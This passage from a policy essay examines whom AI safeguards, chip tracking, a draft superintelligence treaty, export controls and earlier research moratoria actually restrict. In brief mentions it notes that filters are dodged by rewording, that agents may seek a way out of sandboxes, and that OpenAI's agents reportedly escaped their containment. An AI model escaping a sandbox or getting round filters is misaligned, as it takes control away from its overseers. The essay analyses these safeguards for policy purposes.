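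Somebody would also have to run the system. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that it would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the government, operate the servers, and that a single body track where each chip should be, even when the chip changes hands.

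Congress has come close to requiring something of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A draft from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version in March 2026, which would give the Secretary up to a year to require such a mechanism for exported covered chips. Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) reported that by August the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence bill and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to keep it there. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Five days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,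 Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House text included the bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The Chip Security Act may not change any chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the bill's March text, under which a "chip security mechanism" can be "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. If it chose audits, the bill would change what inspectors and warehouse managers do. If it chose signals, the chip or its firmware (built-in software) might change as well. Rehman's main complaint about the audits is that smugglers could move the chips before a scheduled visit, which random inspections would prevent.

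In March 2026 the chip industry's American trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that staff of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately told him they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry also worries that foreign customers may not trust a chip that reports to the US government. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues instead that location reveals little without context. A chip in a Singapore data centre might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This seems to be the better objection,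 because the export rules exist to keep computing power from certain users, and a chip's location is only a rough guide to who is using it.

### Who keeps each measure working

| Measure | Who designs it | Who configures it | Who maintains it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer's researchers | The developer, by choosing what the model should refuse | The developer, with each new version | Anyone who holds the weights |
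| Filters | The developer's safety engineers | The developer, by setting thresholds | The developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Tiered access | The developer's policy staff | Staff who approve applicants | Staff who review accounts | The developer; a verified customer who shares an account gets round it |
| Technical sandbox | Infrastructure engineers | The team that runs the test | Engineers who repair flaws | Administrators; a program that finds a flaw can get out |
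| Chip location checks | The chip maker, to a government standard | The Commerce Department and exporters | Whoever runs the landmark servers | The chip maker, by changing the firmware; Congress, by repealing the requirement |

Only refusal training could work for long without staff, but it is also the easiest of these measures to undo once the weights are public. The others physically restrict the system only while people maintain them.

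### Guns, bridges and values

Philosophers and sociologists have long disagreed about how much of an outcome to attribute to an object. Lawyers mostly treat technology as a neutral tool. Pasquale and Cockfield (2018), in *Beyond Instrumentalism*, call this approach instrumentalist and prefer a "substantivist" one, which examines how technologies shape people's lives and self-understanding.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought sociologists had overlooked the work objects do. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he considers a door that people keep leaving open. A manager could try to discipline everybody who passes, hire a porter, or fit a hydraulic door-closer, which Latour describes as delegating the porter's job to a thing. The door-closer needs a firm push, so it makes life harder for small children, frail people and anyone carrying a parcel. Latour's example began with a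 real door-closer that had broken down, and somebody had put up a notice asking people to shut the door. The task returned to people when the device failed, much as containing OpenAI's agents became a matter for lawyers in November 2026.

Latour extended the argument to guns in *On Technical Mediation* (1994). He argued that a person with a gun is a different actor from the same person without one, and that the gun is also a different object once someone is holding it. Someone who set out only to frighten or hurt may end up killing. He therefore rejected both the American slogan that blames guns for killing and the one that blames people. On this view, a guardrail changes the combination of user and model, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two it acts on. This describes chatbot use well, but it is less help to a court, which cannot fine a combination and has to decide which of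 its members should pay.

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that a design can settle a political question. The roads mentioned earlier were parkways on Long Island, where the planner Robert Moses is said to have built the overpasses too low for buses to keep poor and Black visitors away from the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) replied that the parkways' rules excluded buses anyway. If he is right, the height of the overpasses would have mattered only if somebody had repealed those rules.

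Another of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester. After researchers at the University of California developed it, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, because only large farms could afford the machine. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted against small farmers. By the same reasoning, it matters which biologists a filter shuts out, even if its designers meant them no harm.

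Joseph Pitt defends the opposite position in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan about guns and people. He argues that artefacts neither have nor contain values. Many people with many different values contribute to a design, and inspecting a bridge would not reveal which of those values it contained. In his view, the values belong to Moses and to the officials who approved the plans. Applied to AI, Pitt's argument implies that a model's refusal to discuss nerve gas expresses the values of the developer's staff and that the model has no values in the matter.

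Pitt's view fits the lawsuit well, and he seems to be right about blame, at least for filters, sandboxes and chips. But a value-neutral object can still have effects. A twelve-foot-high bus will not fit under a bridge with nine feet of clearance, whatever anyone values. Someone can agree with Pitt that only people are responsible for a sandbox and still hold that the sandbox confines the system. Pitt and Winner disagree mostly about responsibility and meaning, and much less about where the change happens.

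### Is design more reliable than instruction?

Safety engineers generally prefer to control hazards through design. The hierarchy of controls, which workplace safety agencies teach, ranks ways to deal with a hazard from most to least effective: eliminate it, substitute something less dangerous, add engineering controls such as a guard on a saw, use administrative controls such as training and warning signs, and give workers protective equipment. Measures near the top depend less on workers consistently doing the right thing. The ranking rests largely on engineering judgement, but some good evidence supports it. In 2000 Congress required American employers to use safer needles, such as shielded ones. Elayne Phillips and colleagues (2012) found that hospital workers' injuries from needles and other sharp instruments fell by about 38 per cent in 2001, when the law took effect.

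A 1966 law let the American government set safety standards for new vehicles, and the first standards covered features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Charles Kahane (2015), of the federal road safety agency, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. The total includes lives saved by some technologies that manufacturers adopted before any standard required them.

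Seat belts saved more than half of those lives, 329,715, but they work only if people fasten them. About 14 per cent of Americans wore one in 1983. New York passed the first state law requiring seat belt use in 1984, other states followed, and by 2012, 86 per cent wore one. The device that saved the most lives on Kahane's list therefore needed a rule for manufacturers and then another for drivers and passengers. Regulators had tried to avoid the second rule by requiring a device that kept most new cars of the 1974 model year from starting until the people in front had buckled up, but drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement within about a year.

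The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the standards. He used data from before 1966 to predict the death rate without them, and found that the actual rate was about the same. He proposed that people in safer cars take more risks, so fewer occupants die in each crash but there are more crashes and more pedestrian deaths. Kahane's estimate for seat belts can't settle this, because it compares people's chances of surviving similar crashes and so leaves out any additional crashes that resulted from wearing belts.

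Later research mostly supports a weaker version of Peltzman's claim. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some signs of riskier driving but a much larger gain in safety. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use and deaths across American states and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless, although belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed. In a well-known study of Munich taxis, however, those with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, apparently because drivers with the better brakes drove harder. Drivers can feel better brakes every time they stop, but a collapsible steering column gives them no reason to drive differently.

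AI developers may be more like the taxi drivers. Engineers who trust a sandbox may test more capable agents in it, or watch them less closely, than they would without it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. A bigger difference from car safety is that AI safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, which a steering column does not. Users look for wordings that get past filters, and agents may look for a way out of a sandbox. The record of car safety is good evidence that design can work better than instruction against carelessness, but much weaker evidence about determined opponents.

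The hierarchy can still help sort the AI measures. Sending a flagged query to a weaker model is a substitution, a sandbox is an engineering control, and a verification programme is an administrative one. Eliminating the hazard, which is at the top of the hierarchy, would mean not building the dangerous system.

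## Who or what does a halt to AI research restrict?

One of the most detailed plans for not building a dangerous system is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025; conference version July 2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to stop everyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring other countries into it, though Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist yet.

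The cap of 10²⁴ operations on training runs is one of this draft's controls on chips. Separate articles restrict research, and they would affect people much more directly.

### Controls on chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines that come only from the Dutch company ASML. Governments could therefore watch a few factories and track the chips from there.

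The draft limits new training by the total number of operations in a run:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors on site both have to approve the run, and a technical body that serves the coalition can pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all.

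The draft also sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the draft, nobody could train either model again, but people could keep using them.

These limits are only useful if the coalition knows where the chips are. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 to what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so such a laboratory would have to move its chips off campus if it bought one more. To find existing chips, governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, short-notice inspections and tips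 from whistleblowers. Inspectors at the facilities would check whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones, and would close any facility where they could not tell which.

A rough calculation shows why the line is at 16. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second if it runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format. Sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so someone who kept just below the line would need about 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to break the cap of 10²⁴ operations.

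These controls act on technology about as directly as a treaty can. An inspector can count chips without knowing what their owner intends, and several thousand chips and their electricity supply are hard to hide. Still, the owners can no longer use their property for some purposes, and the controls depend on inspectors, customs officers and informants.

### Controls on research

Better ways of training models are ideas, and as Joy pointed out, anyone can copy an idea. Inspectors have nothing to count because these ideas aren't made in factories.

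Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on methods that move general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power it requires. It would also cover research on better AI chips, ways of manufacturing them, and ways of spreading a training run across many sites, because these would make the chip controls easier to evade. The technical body would review and monitor some of this work. The rest would be illegal, and member states could not conduct it, help with it, share it or allow it at home. Work on narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

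To check compliance, governments would have to find out what particular people were doing. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would interview these people, give whistleblowers confidential ways to report violations, and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues want these methods to be non-invasive, but concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers.

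In one physical check, inspectors would make sure that mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, for example from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. But this check would detect a discovery only once someone had used it in a reported run, so it would miss a researcher who kept the idea private.

| Role | Chip controls | Research restrictions |
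|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Member states and, through them, chip makers, data centres and AI developers | Member states and, through them, researchers and their employers |
| Trigger | The size of a training run or of a cluster of chips | The subject of the research |
| Point of change | Where the chips are and what they compute | What researchers work on, publish and tell one another |
| Burden-bearer | Owners of large clusters, and people who would have used better models | Specialists in AI and chip design, and people who would have used better models |
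| Aim | No superintelligence until people can build it safely | The same |

### Why the draft needs both

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about proposing them. They propose them anyway because AI improves both when developers use more computing power and when researchers find better algorithms. If a treaty limited only computing power, progress would continue through better algorithms.

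Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take a hundredth as many, 10²², in about 4.2 years. After that, a developer could train an equally capable model without telling anyone.

The limit on chips has the same problem. To keep restricting capabilities as tightly, the coalition would have to divide the 16-chip limit by three every year, which would bring it to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a single home computer would reach the limit after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues are not sure that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it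 would be wrong to try.

This is probably the best argument for the research restrictions, and it is partly about privacy. Each improvement in algorithms makes a count of chips less informative, so the coalition has to watch either smaller computers or the people who make the improvements. The draft favors watching tens of thousands of researchers over watching everyone who owns a computer. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment poses a similar choice between closing physics departments and searching every home for glass.

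Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump of this kind might come without the ample warning that a steady decline in required operations would give the coalition. If somebody found a way to build powerful AI with very little computing power, the chip controls would be nearly useless.

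However, the threefold rate may be too high for a world under the treaty. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, and the estimate comes from years when the largest laboratories could run any experiment they could pay for. A cap on training would probably slow algorithmic progress even if research were legal, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers could still find ideas that work at a small scale.

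### Export law already restricts people

The United States already controls technology partly by controlling people, and its export rules do so explicitly. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American company exports technology when it reveals controlled technical information to a foreign citizen inside the United States, even if it ships nothing abroad. This is called a deemed export. The company may need a government licence to show a design to an engineer from China in its California office, but not to show the same design to a British engineer there. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, and published research is exempt.

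In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also prohibited "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese plants without a licence, even if the work involved no American product. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, and the rule made the legality of their jobs uncertain. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in many allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to those who work for Chinese firms.

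When the Commerce Department introduced chip controls in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports, which involve sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals in the United States, from the new licence requirements. An American chip designer therefore needed no additional licence under them for the Chinese engineers it already employed. The department seems to have worried more about Americans taking their skills to China than about Chinese engineers using theirs in America.

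It also tried to extend export controls to AI models themselves. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration abruptly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including access by allied governments. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reported that Americans abroad lost access as well. The block therefore treated Americans abroad the same as the foreigners around them, whereas the 2022 rule restricts Americans wherever they are.

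Export controls are a useful precedent for the draft agreement because they show that a government can regulate what a specialist says or does at work, but they are much narrower. An American chip engineer who can't help a Chinese plant can do the same work in Arizona. The draft would bar researchers from working on prohibited methods anywhere in the coalition, regardless of their nationality.

### Slowing down without a treaty

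Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued for much less dramatic measures in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Progress in AI results from many people's decisions, and each of them could decide differently. A researcher can turn down a job or leave a dangerous result unpublished, an investor can put money elsewhere, and a legislature can pass a modest safety rule. Grace thought that people who worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down because they imagined it would require a single implausible feat, such as a world government or perfect cooperation among rivals.

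Grace pointed out that people often hold back from valuable technologies for ordinary reasons. Without needing a world government, American regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Somebody else will often take the job or fund the company instead, but the replacement may be someone the laboratory ranked lower, or may take months to find, so the choice still has some effect. How much this matters depends on the goal. Grace wanted more time, and many partial delays can add up to that. Scher and colleagues want to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence, and one determined laboratory is enough to defeat that goal even if all the others hold back.

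On Grace's account, a slowdown acts on people almost by definition, but it need not restrict their freedom. For example, a researcher who turns down a job at an AI company for moral reasons gives up an option voluntarily.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Requests fall somewhere between a free choice and a legal duty. In December 2026, a dispute broke out over a request that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly made to OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. According to a New York Times report of 3 December, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. It wanted any further work to go to a small team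 in close contact with the agency.

The companies had alarmed the government by reporting their own progress. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the companies had not broken commonly used encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency was disputing such accounts.

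On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards that protect against quantum computers. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks.

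A pause would change what some cryptographers and their AI models work on, the secrecy changes who can read the results, and the safeguards change which requests the models answer. The safeguards apply to internal models too, so they presumably limit some of the companies' own staff as well as customers. Neither the pause nor the secrecy changes any encryption. As the companies pointed out, the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, and fixing them means replacing the vulnerable software, which both companies plan to do for their own systems by mid-2027.

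The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported care in disclosing dangerous findings but objected to slowing discovery itself. She argued that people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

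The joint statement gives Goldwasser some support, because two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. But a pause could still help with the NSA's reported worry about theft. If an attack still needs a great deal of computing power to complete, a company that stops halfway leaves less for a spy to steal. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong against the hope that a pause would prevent the discovery, but weaker against the hope that it would give people a few more months to replace old encryption. Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether those months are worth a pause, since the evidence is secret.

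Another difficulty is that the request is unpublished, and publication is one of Fuller's requirements for law. A cryptographer at one of the companies may not know whether the government has asked for a halt, on what terms, or what would happen if the company refused. VandeHei reported that the NSA also scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". Such a regime can restrict people, but it is harder for them to comply with or challenge than a statute.

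### When AI systems do the research

The draft agreement's research restrictions depend on a shortage of skilled people. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, would remove this shortage. If a laboratory employed 500 researchers and ran 50,000 copies of a model that could do a researcher's job, government interviewers could talk to all 500 researchers and learn little about the copies' work.

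Copies of an AI model doing research would in some ways be easier to control than human researchers. A person can think anywhere, but a model needs chips to run, and its operator can record everything it writes. As algorithms improve, tracking chips reveals less about what AI research is under way and tracking researchers reveals more, while automating the research has the opposite effect.

But counting chips and capping training runs would not be enough. Much of the draft depends on the distinction between training new models, which it restricts, and running finished ones, which it mostly leaves alone. A model doing AI research is a finished model being run, so inspectors would have to find out what people were asking such models to do, and they could hardly check this without seeing a great deal of other use. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can automate much of AI development,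 governments will have to control the running of models as well as their training, and that this would take more invasive measures. This is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

Automation also complicates Grace's argument. If 50 managers and a data centre can do work that once took several thousand researchers, far fewer people have to choose restraint for progress to slow. But the researchers would lose most of their power to slow a project by refusing to work on it.

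On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. By early August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

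As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement asks governments to prepare the means for a later slowdown. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, so it restricts nobody yet, and the word "frontier" does not specify whether the eventual tools would apply to chips, models, companies or the people who signed. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were more direct and called on the laboratories themselves to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once.

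### A wait before a new model can help build the next

Amodei has since made one of the few concrete proposals for slowing automated AI research. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

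Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Anthropic and its competitors have done this for years in modest ways, for example by having models write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human involved. He doesn't think AI can do this yet but expects it may soon.

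Amodei proposes a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes (passage quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). After a company developed a much more capable model, no one could use it to improve future frontier models for a set time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

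The wait would slow progress less than one might expect because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has its own, but it is less than the sum of the waits because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He expects Anthropic's training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Both sets of estimates come from forecasting models built by the AI Futures Project, a group Lifland writes for, so neither independently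 confirms the other.

Lifland thinks the proposed waiting period is promising but too short, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Häggström, who had earlier compared the race to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he thinks 14 days barely touches the brakes.

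Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry steering regulation to its own advantage. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The charge is more plausible for risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the company than for a waiting period. A large company can afford the first three more easily than a small one, but a waiting period mostly burdens whoever has just built the strongest model. A competitor a few months behind could use that time to catch up, so Anthropic would be asking for a rule that put it at a disadvantage whenever it was in the lead. The company may still benefit from being known for requesting the waiting period.

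Whether the wait restricts machines, staff or firms depends on which role is meant. The rule is addressed to the firm, because the firm decides which models its research teams can use and a regulator could fine it for breaking the rule. The staff bear part of the burden. They keep their jobs and research topics but have to work with the previous model for two or three months. The new model itself does not change. It could design a better training method on the first day of the wait, so the firm has to make sure that nobody asks it to, probably by limiting which accounts and computers can run it.

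If the model is an agent that chooses its own tasks, the firm also has to keep it from starting the halted research unprompted. This would require technical barriers and monitoring, so the halt would restrict the system much as a sandbox does. OpenAI's escaped agents suggest that such barriers may sometimes fail.

Amodei proposes legislation under which a new model "cannot be used" to enhance future ones, but this wording does not specify who must refrain. Anthropic promises that "we will not apply that model" to such research, which binds only Anthropic. If Anthropic put a new model on sale during the 14 days, a customer at another laboratory could use it to improve a competing model without breaking anyone's promise. A law that bound only the developer would leave the same gap, and enforcing one that bound every user would require some way to find out how customers used the model.

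## Whom and what did earlier restrictions on research change?

Scientists and governments restricted research long before anyone proposed halting work on AI, and in some cases what happened next is well documented. The four restrictions below range from an appeal among colleagues to a threat of prison.

| Restriction | Who imposed it | Whom it bound | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Eleven scientists, by open letter | Nobody formally; the signatories appealed to scientists everywhere | Colleagues' disapproval |
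| Limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, 2001–09 | President George W. Bush | Federal agencies and the scientists they funded | Loss of federal money |
| Pause on funding for gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | The US government | Federal agencies and the virologists they funded | Loss of federal money |
| Secrecy orders on patent applications, 1940–45 | The US Patent Office | Inventors and firms that had applied for a patent | Loss of the patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

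### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They usually multiplied this recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, shelved some of his laboratory's work after a colleague warned that genes from a tumour virus might get into the bacteria and endanger staff. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students.

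In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

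A history by the US National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody had the job of checking, but the field was small, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result. Scientists also gave up fairly little by complying, because the moratorium lasted about seven months and did not cover most recombinant DNA research. In November 1974, while it was in force, Stanford even applied for a patent on the basic method of gene cloning.

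About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Most agreed to go ahead if researchers matched the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described two types of containment. Physical containment consisted of rules for staff and features of buildings. Even at the lowest of four risk levels, nobody could eat or smoke in the laboratory. At the next level, staff also could not pipette by mouth. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered before leaving. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and carrier DNA that could grow only in particular hosts. Berg and colleagues expected biological containment to do the most to stop recombinant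 DNA from spreading. Some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, still had to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the proposals into guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of *E. coli* altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama bred the first such strain, which depended on a nutrient scarce in the human gut.

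Of the four restrictions, this one changed a technology most directly. If a careless technician spilled the weakened bacteria, nearly all of them would die, even if the technician had never read the guidelines. But researchers used the strain because the guidelines required it, and the NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding grants. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow them. Congress passed no statute, although the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977. That year it also emerged that researchers in San Francisco had cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They had destroyed the clones and started again.

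Within a few years, experience convinced most biologists that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. There was probably no disaster to prevent, so the case is weak evidence that containment prevents disasters, though it is better evidence that a profession can stop for a few months and use the time to make its tools safer.

### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and researchers obtained them by destroying embryos. In August 2001, President Bush allowed federal funding for research on them for the first time, but only on cell lines (populations of cells that keep renewing themselves) that already existed. There were 21 such lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Scientists could still make and study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had a federal grant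 for the approved lines had to do the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how this affected American research. They took 16 important early papers on these cells and counted separately how often American and foreign authors cited them each year. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became a major field at about the same time and that no new policy affected. For example, if American citations of the stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and citations of the RNA interference papers doubled in both groups, American stem cell research would be at half its expected level.

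By this measure, American output was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and an average of 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Furman and colleagues put the overall shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent.

The policy can't have caused much of the fall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. After the 2000 election, the new administration put grant applications for this research on hold, and nobody knew whether it would fund any. That uncertainty is the likelier cause, and it may have led scientists to avoid the field before the policy was announced.

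Much of the recovery came from scientists who could find other money or partners. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 per cent on average and recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other American institutions fell by 46 per cent and recovered only in part. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several Harvard professors ran a second laboratory for work that federal grants could not support. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State funding came too late to explain the start of the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to pay for research projects, did so only in December 2005.

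Bush's limits therefore changed who did the research, who paid for it and who Americans worked with much more than they changed what the world learned about stem cells. A professor at a small state university had fewer ways around the limits than a professor at Harvard. The policy didn't necessarily fail, because a privately funded recovery is consistent with Bush's aim of keeping taxpayers from supporting the destruction of more embryos.

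The technology also changed in a way that citations of the 16 papers would capture poorly. In 2007 teams in Japan and Wisconsin turned ordinary human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. The controversy over using embryos was one reason to look for such a method, but it is unclear how much the American funding limits contributed.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

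Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent a new or stronger ability. In October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories, the American government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air.

According to a question-and-answer document from the U.S. Government (2014), work under federal contracts had stopped, while scientists with existing grants were to pause voluntarily. The NIH identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the scientists in charge. It then had to settle with each of them which experiments were covered, because that depended on a prediction about what a virus would become.

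The flu researcher Yoshihiro Kawaoka told KCUR (2014) that he would pause experiments the government had already approved. Flu researchers had recently observed a year-long voluntary moratorium. Kawaoka doubted that any new rules would satisfy critics who wanted zero risk.

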